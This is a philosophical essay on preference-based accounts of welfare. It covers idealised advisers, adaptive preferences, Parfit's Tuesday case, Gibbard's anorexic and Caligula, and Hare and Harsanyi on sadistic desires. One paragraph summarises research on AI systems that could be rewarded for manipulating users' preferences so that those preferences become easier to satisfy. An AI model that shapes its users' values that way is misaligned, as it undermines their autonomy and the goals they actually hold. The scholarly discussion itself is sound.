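Connie Rosati, who criticised all-knowing advisers, made a proposal of this kind, known as two-tier internalism, in her 1996 article *Internalism and the Good for a Person*. Something can be good for Mara only if she would care about it, on behalf of her actual self, under certain conditions. Those conditions must be ones whose results would matter to her when she thinks about her interests in ordinary good circumstances. Roughly, she must be awake, sober and calm, and not overlooking any readily available facts.

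Rosati's proposal deals well with some earlier problems. Mara can exclude a daily session of picturing bedsores at breakfast, which Brandt's test couldn't, because she wouldn't care what she wanted after that treatment. For the same reason, she can dismiss an adviser whose character means nothing to her. The proposal also offers an answer to Enoch, who asked why anyone should idealise preferences at all. The answer is that Mara herself cares what she would want under those conditions.

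The proposal works less well if Mara is afraid of the stage. She might not care what a version of herself who had performed for a year would want, because she dreads becoming that person. That version's preferences would then have no authority over her, and her rating of 4 for musical expression would stand. Rosati could reply that Mara would care if she thought about it calmly. But if Mara does think about it calmly and still doesn't care, the theorist must either accept the result or look for conditions better than calm, which someone would also have to choose.

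### A regress and a circle

Critics often confuse two ways this can go wrong. In a regress, Mara needs another method to justify each method she uses. She trusts her informed self because her calm self does, and then has to ask why her calm self is a good judge. In a circle, she uses a method to justify itself. Her calm self says that calm people are the best judges, and she accepts this without further justification.

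A regress gives Mara no verdict unless she stops at an unapproved method, and a circle gives her one too easily. For example, if a family votes on how to choose its holidays, it may well vote for voting. If the father settles the question instead, he may decide that fathers should decide. Either method can be used to approve itself, so self-approval gives the family no reason to prefer one over the other.

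The regress can be harmless in practice. If Mara trusts the same adviser when she is calm, when she is calmer, and after a month in the mountains, she has little reason to keep checking. Frankfurt's decisive commitment may be best understood as the point at which further questions would make no difference. This reassurance doesn't extend to the circle, since a method that supports its own use doesn't show what results any other method would give.

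### A toy model of reflection

An invented model shows what can happen when Mara uses her preferences to revise those same preferences. Let w be the share of weight that she gives her father's approval, so that everything else she cares about gets 1 − w. Each time she reflects, she asks how much weight each side deserves, and she uses her current weights to answer. Approval gets a score of w × w and everything else gets (1 − w) × (1 − w). She then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1:

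new w = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

If she starts at 0.6, the scores are 0.36 and 0.16, and her new weight is 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69.

| Number of reflections | Starting at 0.6 | Starting at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Each reflection squares the ratio of the two weights. If w starts at 0.6, the ratio goes from 1.5 to 2.25 to about 5.1 and keeps growing, so w approaches 1. If w starts at 0.4, the ratio starts below 1 and shrinks towards 0, so w approaches 0. Reflection leaves 0, ½ and 1 unchanged, but only 0 and 1 are stable against small disturbances. If Mara starts at 0.51 instead of ½, seven reflections take her past 0.99.

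If Mara gives her father's approval a weight of 1, she judges everything by it, including whether she cares too much about it, and she is content with her answer. If she gives it a weight of 0, she is equally content with the opposite answer. Which weight she ends up with depends on where she started, and she might have started at 0.6 only because her father had phoned the night before and been unusually kind. Her contentment with the result therefore doesn't show that her starting point was sound.

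The model's formula produces this split, and other formulas would not. If each reflection instead moved Mara halfway from her current weight to 0.3, she would approach 0.3 wherever she began. The 0.3 would come from the formula and not from anything she learned, even though this result looks more like a discovery than the split does. Convergence would be more impressive if many different methods, none of them designed to favour 0.3, led her there.

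### Rival idealisations

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) asks whether any procedure for idealising a person has this kind of authority. It imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She regards reading it as brainwashing, but if she read it, she would say that it had shown her a better way to live, so it is unclear whether her idealised self should have read it.

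One option is to pick a procedure without consulting the person's attitudes. Carlsmith thinks full information is the best candidate, since it prevents mistakes about means. But someone with full information might be almost unrecognisable. He pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why they are better than happy puppies. Information may also fail to settle conflicts between things a person wants for their own sake. If ordinary knowledge of the world can't determine what she should want for its own sake, it is hard to see why complete knowledge could.

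Rosati's second tier instead lets the person's attitudes choose the procedure. Carlsmith objects that people can be as torn about procedures as about anything else. Like Watson, he also asks why such attitudes should have priority. Someone may want a co-worker to suffer and also want to be free of that desire, but both are desires. This option would also make a person's preferences about procedures infallible, although people do revise them. If Mara learned that her favourite way of reflecting would make her stop loving music, she might reasonably give up that way of reflecting and keep her love of music.

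The theorist could require Mara's attitudes about procedures to be idealised as well, but that brings back the circularity. Carlsmith compares it to defining the best voting procedure as the one that the best voting procedure would select. Adding a requirement that the idealised attitudes approve of the procedure that produced them rules out very little. Even brainwashing might pass, since if somebody brainwashed Mara into caring only about paperclips, she might approve of having been brainwashed.

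Carlsmith allows that different procedures may converge, or at least agree on much. Hardly any plausible version of a person would want to spend her life eating bricks, so she can treat that as a mistake even if her idealised selves disagree about everything else. Mara's advisers similarly agreed that law came last. Where idealised selves disagree, though, he thinks none has authority over a person unless she grants it: "You have to actively create yourself, often in the here and now." This may be good advice, but it limits what the theorist can claim. If Mara creates a new standard by deciding to stop caring about approval, she hasn't discovered that approval was worth less to her all along.

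The same difficulty affects coherent extrapolated volition, a goal for AI that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Roughly, the AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want, and act only where those extrapolated wishes agreed. Relying on who people wish they were gives higher-order preferences an authority that Watson denied they have. It is also unclear whether people's present wishes or their extrapolated ones should govern the extrapolation. Requiring agreement is a sensible precaution, but agreement within one method of extrapolation doesn't show that another method would reach the same result.

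### Choosing a life and the values that go with it

Shogenji (2025), in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, tries to correct a person's values without an idealised self. On this theory, a person's life goes well at a given time to the extent that the conditions she is aware of match what she values then. Shogenji thinks an adviser like Railton's can't define welfare, because the adviser is supposed to want what would improve Mara's life, and so we already need to know what an improvement would be.

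Because careers change people's values, a person can choose her future values partly by choosing a career. Shogenji gives the example of someone who now values two lives equally, one as a modestly successful musician and one of idle self-indulgence. If idleness would gradually bore her, while life as a musician would make her love music more, she should become a musician. Her present liking for idleness is defective because acting on it would leave her less satisfied than she could have been.

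Suppose Mara rates the lives of a musician and a nurse using scores her adviser reached by trying those careers in different orders. To compare the two lives, she should judge each by the values she would have while living it, much as Heathwood does.

| | By her values as a musician | By her values as a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Life as a musician | 7 | 5 |
| Life as a nurse | 6 | 8 |

She would prefer music if she were a musician and nursing if she were a nurse. Shogenji would instead compare the 7 for music in the first column with the 8 for nursing in the second. If both columns use the same scale, nursing is better, and the woman would agree in either career.

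Shogenji says that a person regrets a choice if another available life would have been better by this comparison, and ratifies it otherwise. She would always ratify at least one option, and may ratify several. When two lives involve very different values, there may be no fact about which is better, which is different from their being equally good. Mara could then choose either career without regret.

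This is a real correction. Mara's present values can be defective because of where they will lead, and she can say so without appealing to values independent of what people want. But the theory gives little weight to her wish to care less about approval. Suppose that twenty years at her father's old firm would make his approval worth 9 to her, and that she would get plenty of it. By Shogenji's comparison, law at 9 beats nursing at 8. If the scales aren't comparable, law may still be one of the choices she could ratify. Either way, the theory may favor a career that would leave her caring a great deal about approval, though she now wants to care less.

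Shogenji could answer that Mara's wish affects how her life goes now, since foreseeing such a future may make her unhappy. That gives the wish some weight, but only until she stops having it. The theory also lets people succeed easily by learning to want whatever they are going to get, which is the worry about adaptive preferences.

### Whose standpoint should judge the change

By Mara's present values, law scores 2 and nursing scores 5. If nursing would leave her rating of useful work at 5, then by the values she would have in each career, law scores 9 and nursing still scores 5. Somebody who wanted her to go into law could therefore recommend it as the career that would satisfy her most, and then make that true by shaping her values over twenty years.

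*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) studies this problem for AI systems that can influence their users' preferences. Designers who assume that preferences stay fixed may unintentionally reward a system for making users' preferences easier to satisfy. The paper represents each stage of a person's preferences by its own reward function, which scores outcomes as she would at that stage. It compares eight ways of deciding which scores should count.

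A system could judge everything by the preferences a person starts with. This would stop it from talking Mara into law, but it would also count against changes she would be glad of, such as coming to love performing. Judging by her final preferences would permit those changes, but would also reward the system for manipulating her into approving of the result. Judging each moment by her preferences at that moment has a similar weakness, because the system can do well by making her easy to please early on. The system could also use the preferences she would have developed without its influence, but her father may have shaped those instead.

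A more cautious rule permits influencing Mara only if the outcome is at least as good as leaving her alone by every set of preferences involved. It would forbid steering her into law, since her present self objects. It could also forbid helping her to care less about her father's approval, if that made her life worse by her current preferences. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight approaches either risk influence that people wouldn't want or are too cautious. To choose among them, Mara would need a preference about which of her selves should decide, and that preference might also change.

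## Adapted, eccentric and cruel preferences

Mara's father could shape her values by keeping her among his friends for twenty years. Poverty can also shape people's values, without anyone planning it, so that they come to want roughly what they can get. They may be content with their preferences, which may also be consistent and well informed. The same can be true of preferences that strike most people as mad or vicious, and critics of preference-based ethics rely heavily on such cases.

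### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster uses it to criticise utilitarianism in an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). If a farmer fenced off the vine, a preference utilitarian would record no loss, because the fox doesn't want the grapes. But the fox stopped wanting them only because it couldn't have them. Elster calls a preference formed this way adaptive.

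The fox might now falsely believe that the grapes are sour, or it might know how they taste but have lost its liking for sweet fruit. Elster counts only the loss of liking as adaptation and treats the false belief as a kind of wishful thinking. Better information, such as a taste of the grapes, would end the wishful thinking, but the adapted fox has no false belief to correct.

Adaptation can be hard to tell from learning. Amartya Sen pointed out that a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city may prefer it once he lives there. He may have found out what city life is like or just got used to it. Elster suggests asking what would happen if he moved back. If he had learned something, he would still prefer the city, but if he had only adapted, he would soon prefer the country again. The test isn't perfect, since an addict's new tastes are also hard to reverse.

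Elster has no objection to people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Such people act on a second-order desire, while adaptation happens without the person's awareness. He thinks people who plan their own characters usually learn to place more value on what they have, whereas people who adapt disparage what they can't have and often end up wanting even less than they could get.

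Elster also offers a formal test of whether preferences are autonomous. When a person's options change, she may become indifferent between things she used to rank, or start to rank things she used to be indifferent between. But she should never reverse a strict preference. Suppose a man would rather be a free civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once he is in the camp and can only be a prisoner or a guard, he would rather be a guard than either a prisoner or a free civilian. He has reversed two of his preferences, and Elster concludes that they are not autonomous.

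This extends the method of consistency from one moment to a stretch of time, and a theorist can apply it without judging how bad it is to be a guard. It needs an exception for learning, which can reverse a preference for good reasons. A man who merely becomes indifferent between freedom and prison also passes the test. Elster would see that as Stoic self-mastery, though the man might have just given up.

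Costella proposes a different test, the "opportunity pump", under which adaptation is irrational if it leads a person to strictly prefer her reduced set of opportunities to her original set. A fox that became indifferent to grapes it couldn't reach would pass, but one that would give something up to have the vine fenced off would fail. Costella doubts that autonomy is a good criterion of rationality, and thinks philosophers have confused whether adaptive preferences are rational with whether they contribute to well-being.

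People can also adapt in the opposite direction and want whatever they lack. Elster takes an example from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, in which someone accepts any trade that gives her more of the good she has less of. With ½ a unit of wine and 1½ of bread, she accepts ¾ of wine and ½ of bread. She now has less bread than wine, so she accepts ¼ of wine and ¾ of bread. Each trade was an improvement by her preferences at the time, but after both she has half as much of each good as she started with. Elster finds this case less troubling for ethics than the fox's, because losing the habit would make her both freer and better off, while losing an adaptive preference may make a person freer but more miserable.

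### Widows, wives and brick carriers

Sen's best-known evidence of adaptation comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. Martha Nussbaum later described several women in India whose expectations had adjusted to their circumstances. Vasanti stayed for years with an abusive husband and regarded the abuse as part of a woman's lot. Jayamma carried bricks for decades and didn't think it wrong that men were paid more and could expect promotion to easier work. In a village in Andhra Pradesh, malnourished women without reliable clean water seem to have felt no anger about their situation until they learned about it through a government programme.

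The methods of correction do fairly well here. The women in the village began to demand better conditions once they had information. Jayamma needed money to live, so her acceptance of lower pay conflicted with other things she wanted. A theorist can say this on the basis of Jayamma's own values, just as a theorist can say on the basis of Mara's that Mara was wrong about law. Vasanti disliked being beaten even while she thought it normal. Deprivation rarely makes people stop wanting food, safety or freedom from pain, so a theorist can usually appeal to these wants when correcting the preferences that deprivation has shaped.

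The methods do worse when the adapted preference is not a means to anything else. Someone who has never been to school may have no wish to learn, and no other aim that education would serve. If she still wouldn't want an education when fully informed about it, the theorist can't say that she is missing anything. Elster's test for reversals doesn't help, because she never had the opposite preference. Sen and Williams argue in their introduction that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may have too little experience to think of it. They conclude that freedom can be valuable to people who don't desire it. A preference-based theorist who counts only actual desires has to deny this.

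### Whether a preference's origin can make it defective

One might reply that the woman's indifference to education shouldn't count because of where it came from. The argument would go like this:

1. She doesn't want an education because she could never have had one.
2. If she could have had one, she would have wanted it.
3. So her preference reflects her limited options and not what education is like.
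4. So it doesn't determine how good education would be for her.

The step from 3 to 4 would be reasonable if preferences tracked value, since a preference that would have matched her options whatever they were is little evidence of their worth. But if her preferences ground her good, there is no independent value that they could fail to track. Hubin describes a man who came to enjoy turning on taps through a silly process, and still counts the man's desire to do it. A theorist who agrees with Hubin about that desire needs a special reason to treat adapted preferences differently.

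Elster's reason is that adapted wants are not autonomous, but he admits that he can't define an autonomous want, and he can only list processes that produce non-autonomous ones. He does offer a way to rule out one of these processes. If a woman wants to stay at home, is free to stay and knows that she is free to leave, then necessity didn't shape her want. This test only helps with people who have options, and the difficult cases concern people without them.

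Donald Bruckner defends adaptation more directly. He argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that philosophers have been too quick to dismiss them. Someone who can't become a concert pianist and comes to care more about teaching seems to have done something sensible. For Bruckner, an adaptation is good if the person herself would endorse it on reflection. He concedes that this test needs more work, because people can endorse irrational things on reflection, including their own intransitive preferences, and requiring full information would be too demanding. The test makes a person's higher-order attitudes decisive, so the preference of a woman who has learned to want very little would fail if she resents having learned this, but not if she is proud of it.

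Dorsey thinks the discussion of adaptation is a distraction, because a preference's being adaptive doesn't explain why we should discount it. Two women might both love a quiet life at home, know the same facts about other lives and endorse their preference when they think about it, though one turned down several jobs and the other never had the chance of one. If the quiet life is just as good for both of them, the history of the second woman's preference makes no difference to her welfare. Someone who thinks it is worse for her may be responding to the injustice of denying her a job, which was wrong however she feels about it now. And if she is afraid of her husband or misinformed about work, that explains what is wrong with her preference better than its being adaptive does.

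This seems right about welfare, and it also suits the practical problem that *Disability, rationality, and justice* raises. Many disabled people deny that their disability is a disadvantage, and dismissing what they say as adaptation would add to the injustices they already face. But people sometimes adapt to mistreatment and say they are satisfied, and taking them at their word could hide the mistreatment. On Dorsey's view, a limited set of options is a reason to check for fear, false beliefs and suppressed wishes. If the check finds none, the history of the preference gives no further reason to overrule it.

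Elster could answer that autonomy matters in addition to welfare. He asks whether the Industrial Revolution was good for the British if it made their wants grow faster than their incomes. Here is his case with invented numbers.

| State of society | By the wants people had before industry | By the wants industry gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Before industry | 6 | 2 |
| Industrial | 3 | 4 |
| Industrial and richer | 5 | 7 |

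Before industrialisation, people were living in the best of the three states by their own preferences. After it, they would hate to go back, but they are frustrated because they can imagine being richer. If the numbers are only rankings, a utilitarian has no basis for a recommendation, since the two sets of preferences conflict. If the numbers are comparable, she should compare the 6 that people had with the 4 they got, and regret industrialisation. Elster finds this unacceptable because he thinks a large gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a small loss of satisfaction. He adds that nobody wants to solve social problems with tranquillisers.

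Many people will agree with Elster. But the villagers in his story didn't want autonomy, so its value to them can't come from the wants they originally had. It might come from the wants they acquired later, but Elster doesn't make it depend on those either. He is no longer using some preferences to correct others, and is instead weighing the satisfaction of preferences against something else.

### Pain on a Tuesday

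Parfit describes a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, an odd preference that nothing unusual in his history explains. He knows what agony is like, wants to stay as he is, and has consistent plans. None of the methods reveals a fault in him at the moment he chooses agony next Tuesday over a minor pain on Wednesday.

The philosopher Sharon Street replies that the example leaves out too much. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell 2009) describes the two ways she fills it in. In one version, the man's attitude changes at midnight. On Monday he books an agonising operation for Tuesday, and on Tuesday he does all he can to cancel it. His earlier and later selves conflict, almost as if another person took over his body once a week. It may be wrong of his Monday self to make his Tuesday self suffer, but that sounds more like a moral complaint than a charge of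 irrationality.

In Street's other version, he stays indifferent all through Tuesday. He feels the pain but doesn't mind it, as a Buddhist monk might not mind hot coals. It is then doubtful that he suffers, and it seems sensible for him to schedule painful operations for the one day when he won't mind them.

Chappell objects that the calm man doesn't care about Tuesdays as such. If somebody locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he would notice one day that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. His preferences may therefore depend on how pain feels to him, not on the date. To isolate the date, Chappell imagines a machine that can give the man the same experiences on any day. He must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, while the machine makes him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to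 suffering on Tuesdays, and if he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as before.

This is a good reply to Street, because it restores the feature that made the example troubling. But it also restores the man's aversion to the agony on the day itself. The main issue in Parfit's argument from agony is whether a preference-based theorist can use that aversion against his choice beforehand. As Edward presents it, the argument concerns someone who doesn't care about future agony:

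1. This person has a reason to avoid future agony.
2. Subjectivism about reasons, the view that people have reason only to satisfy their present desires, implies that he has no such reason.
3. So subjectivism is false.

Sobel replies that this defines subjectivism too narrowly. A person in agony intensely wants it to stop, so when Tuesday comes, the man's own attitudes will give him a reason to end it. Sobel adds the principle that if a person will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help bring it about. A subjectivist can accept this principle because it only extends reasons from one time to another, without specifying what anyone should want.

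Parfit could ask what gives this principle its authority, since the man doesn't accept it on Monday and nothing he wants then commits him to it. In this it resembles the principles about gambles and past opportunities that the arguments against cyclic preferences needed. Still, it assumes much less than the claim that agony is bad whatever anyone feels about it. A theory of welfare like Heathwood's doesn't need the principle, because it counts the man's Tuesday as bad for him if he hates it on Tuesday, whatever he thought on Monday.

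Parfit held that the nature of agony gives us reason to avoid it, and that disliking a sensation is different from having a desire about it. In *Pain for Objectivists*, Sobel (2005) concludes that Parfit and Scanlon have not produced a plausible rival to the desire-based account in their attempts to explain reasons of taste by pleasure and pain without basing them on desires. The case of the calm monk on the coals suggests why this is difficult. If he has no reason to avoid the sensation because he doesn't mind it, then everyone else's reason to avoid it seems to depend on minding it. Someone who thinks the sensation is bad in itself has to say that the monk has a reason to jump off.

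### The coherent anorexic

Allan Gibbard imagined a woman who would rather starve to death than be plump enough to stay alive. She knows how thin she is and what will happen to her, and her preference fits with everything else she wants.

Real people with anorexia usually differ from Gibbard's woman. They often misjudge their own bodies, want to live as well as to be thin, and may later be grateful for treatment, so each of the methods has something to correct. Street's reply about eccentrics applies here too. To be fully coherent, Gibbard's woman must find, on calm reflection, that her friends, her work and every plan for next year matter less to her than her weight. Such a person is hard to picture, and the feeling that she is making a mistake may come from picturing someone more familiar.

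Even so, she is a harder case than the man with the Tuesdays, because he will mind his agony when it comes, whereas she will have no preferences after she starves and so can't object later. Before she dies, she will be hungry and weak for months and will want that to stop, but she has taken this into account. A theorist could compare her death with the life she would have if a doctor changed what she wanted. If she would come to love that life, it would contain far more satisfaction. But by the same reasoning, twenty years at her father's old firm could be best for Mara. And if no treatment would change what the woman wants, the comparison may favour starving.

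Gibbard's own view allows people to call her irrational without claiming that she has overlooked anything. He thinks, roughly, that to call a preference rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. Someone who calls the woman irrational is therefore expressing acceptance of norms that forbid starving oneself for the sake of a figure. This explains how we can disagree with her, but our criticism relies on our own norms, and she can go on disagreeing with us without contradicting herself.

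### Street's Caligula

Street's own theory relies heavily on this kind of internal agreement. According to *Objectivity and Truth*, a 2010 commentary on her work, Street is a constructivist who holds that a fact is a reason for someone to act if that person's judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons. She bases reasons on evaluative judgements where other theorists use preferences, but she corrects those judgements in a way that resembles reflective equilibrium. Mara's judgement that law is worth choosing for its free evenings fails the test once she accepts the truth about lawyers' hours.

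Street calls her position Humean because she thinks there are no values that every agent must share. She therefore accepts that there could be an ideally coherent Caligula, another of Gibbard's inventions, who values torturing people for fun and whose other values and beliefs are all consistent with this. On her theory, he has reason to torture. *Pragmatism and Moral Objectivity* observes that every non-realist theory, not just Street's, faces such "strange and repugnant characters".

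The usual methods would not correct the cruel man's preferences. They are already consistent by stipulation. More vivid information about his victims would sicken most people, but he would enjoy it. He also likes being cruel, so he has no higher-order desire to change that we could appeal to.

*Objectivity and Truth* lists four replies that Street makes. One is that hardly any human being could meet the conditions, since a real tyrant's beliefs and values would not be in perfect harmony. This reply is fair, and it means the theory probably implies that the actual Caligula's cruelty is wrong by his own standards. But that conclusion depends on his happening to have other values.

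She also suggests that if we imagined the coherent Caligula in full detail, it would seem less absurd that he has these reasons. This approach worked rather well for the calm man on Tuesday, because the details removed his suffering. Details about Caligula make him stranger, and perhaps more like an alien than a wicked man, but they don't reduce his victims' suffering.

Street also replies that we needn't share Caligula's reasons, that we may condemn him, and that we would be within our rights to stop him. These claims are true on her theory, given what most of us value. They matter in practice, since nobody needs Caligula's agreement to lock him up. But none of them implies that he has made a mistake. A realist wants to say that he is wrong to torture, and Street can say so only from a standpoint he doesn't share.

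She may be able to soften this by separating moral reasons from a person's reasons overall, and a reader of the blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), by the pseudonymous exapologist, reports that she does. Torture could then be morally wrong for Caligula even though he has most reason to go ahead. The reader infers that if torture is wrong whatever anyone's attitudes are, moral truths don't depend on attitudes, and a constructivist about reasons will need some other account of those truths. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) raises five objections to the theory's supposed strengths, one of which is that it allows people to be mistaken without making substantive normative assumptions.

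Kantians try to show that Caligula is inconsistent. Julia Markovits argues in *Moral Reason* that immoral action is a kind of incoherence, and *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?* (Sobel 2016) takes up her challenge to those who disagree. Kantians typically argue that anyone who treats her own ends as worth pursuing must think that ends matter because people have them, and so must respect other people's ends too. The step from "this matters to me" to "this matters because someone wants it" is doubtful. Popeye can eat spinach because he likes it without thinking that anyone's likings, including his own, give him reasons. Caligula can treat his own aims in the same way, and he then has no general principle to apply to his victims.

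Caligula is less of a problem for preference-based ethics as a theory of welfare. It implies that torturing people is good for him if he wants to do it for its own sake and it doesn't frustrate his other preferences. That is unpleasant, but it doesn't imply that anyone should let him do it. Many people find it especially outrageous when cruel people benefit from their cruelty, which makes sense only if cruelty can benefit them. Whether he may torture people also depends on his victims, and a moral theory has to combine their preferences with his.

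### Harsanyi's exclusion of malice

In his chapter in Sen and Williams's collection, Harsanyi bases moral decisions on people's "true" preferences, those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. He admits that some true preferences are malicious, such as those that come from sadism, envy or resentment. He excludes these entirely when adding up society's utilities, however strong they are.

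Harsanyi starts from the claim that all our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. Harsanyi therefore excludes the hostile part of a spiteful person's personality from the moral community, while still counting the person as a member.

Excluding malicious preferences clearly doesn't follow from the spiteful man's own preferences, since his malice has already survived Harsanyi's test of information and reasoning. It also conflicts with the principle of preference autonomy, if that principle is supposed to settle what counts morally as well as what is good for him. Sen and Williams conclude that the motive for the exclusion is "a simple moral one", and that no formal rule about preferences would capture it. For example, a ban on preferences that oppose other people's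 preferences would also exclude many moral attitudes, including Harsanyi's own objection to envy. Sen and Williams add that Harsanyi gets his utility numbers from choices that are consistent as a whole, so once he has removed the malice from a person's preferences, the rest may not be consistent enough to yield numbers.

A defender might base the exclusion on everybody's preferences about which preferences to count. Most people would presumably vote to ignore sadism. But in some societies most people would also vote to ignore the wishes of a despised minority. The defender would need a reason to accept one vote and reject the other, and would also have to decide whether sadists may vote.

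The economist Ng proposes a more even-handed exclusion, which ignores people's concern for the welfare of others, whether kind or malicious, except where it affects their own feelings. This avoids singling out malice as a bad motive. But it leaves out much of what people care about most, because Ng wants social decisions to depend on welfare rather than preferences. It also still counts the pleasure that a sadist takes in his victim's pain.

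So Harsanyi's exclusion is an addition to preference-based ethics. That doesn't make it a bad principle, and goodwill is a sensible foundation for morality. But if goodwill determines which preferences count, preferences alone don't determine what is morally better.

### Hare's fanatic

R. M. Hare, whose essay appears in the same collection as Harsanyi's, tries to do without an exclusion because he thinks the logic of moral words is enough. On his view, to say that someone ought to do something is to prescribe it for every situation exactly like this one, including those in which the speaker is in somebody else's place. So a person making a moral judgement has to imagine herself in the position of everyone affected, with their desires instead of her own. If she gives equal weight to every position, Hare argues, she will choose whatever satisfies the most desire overall. Like Harsanyi, he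 counts only the desires people would have if fully informed and unconfused.

The fanatic had given Hare trouble for years. On an earlier version of his theory, a Nazi could pass the test of universalising if he was consistent enough to say that he too should die if he turned out to be Jewish. Hare now asks the Nazi to set aside all his ideals when judging. Those ideals then count only as one affected person's desires, weighted by their strength. The judgement goes against an ordinary Nazi, because his victims' desire to live is far stronger than his desire to be rid of them.

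Hare accepts that if a Nazi's desire were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering, it ought to be satisfied. He replies that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong, and that our horror at the imaginary one comes from moral intuitions we learned for ordinary life, which are unreliable guides to far-fetched cases.

Hare's first defence concerns a single fanatic with enormous desires, but a theory that adds up desires can reach the same result with many mild ones. If ten million people each want a minority gone with a strength of 1, and a thousand victims each want to stay with a strength of 5,000, the total is ten million against five million. Hare can reply that most of the ten million wouldn't feel this way if they knew the facts, and that persecution has terrible side effects. Both replies are strong, because actual hatred of minorities is sustained by false beliefs. But the victims'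 safety would still depend on how many well-informed people dislike them.

Hare's other defence is reasonable as practical advice. People should, as he recommends, learn simple principles against cruelty and keep to them without calculating. But the objection applies to ordinary cases as well as strange ones, because it concerns how the theory explains verdicts that everyone accepts. If Hare is right, persecution is wrong because the desires against it outweigh the desires for it.

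An example with invented numbers shows how the theories differ. A sadist's desire to make a victim suffer has a strength of 8. The victim's desire to avoid suffering has a strength of 20, and a friend's desire that the victim be spared has a strength of 5. In this example, all these desires survive full information, and neither the sadist nor the friend would feel anything whether or not the victim suffers.

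| | Hare: count everything | Harsanyi: leave out malice | Ng: leave out concern for others, kind or malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sadist | 8 − 20 − 5 = −17 | −20 − 5 = −25 | −20 |
| Four sadists | 32 − 20 − 5 = 7 | −20 − 5 = −25 | −20 |

With one sadist, all three theories forbid the cruelty. In Hare's, the sadist's desire still counts as 8 points in favour but is outweighed. With three sadists the total would be −1, and a fourth would make the cruelty right, though nothing would have changed for the victim. Hare would point again to side effects, and to the chance of curing the sadists or offering them substitute pleasures. But in offering substitutes, he treats the frustration of their desire as a real loss, for which they should have something in return if possible.

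Showing that the sadist's desire is wrong requires a reason to give it no weight even when no other preference conflicts with it. Harsanyi's principle of goodwill gives such a reason. Universalising doesn't, because when Hare imagines himself in the sadist's position, he takes on the sadist's desire and wants it satisfied. Universalising does require the sadist to consider other people as well. If he refuses, Hare can say that he isn't making a moral judgement, but a sadist who never claimed to be making one doesn't have to retract anything.

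Sen and Williams complain that theories like Hare's treat ideals the same way as likings. The Nazi fanatic doesn't think his ideal matters because he holds it, and his opponents don't think that about their ideals either. But Hare counts their conviction that persecution is an outrage the same way he counts the Nazi's conviction that it is a duty, as a desire with a certain strength.
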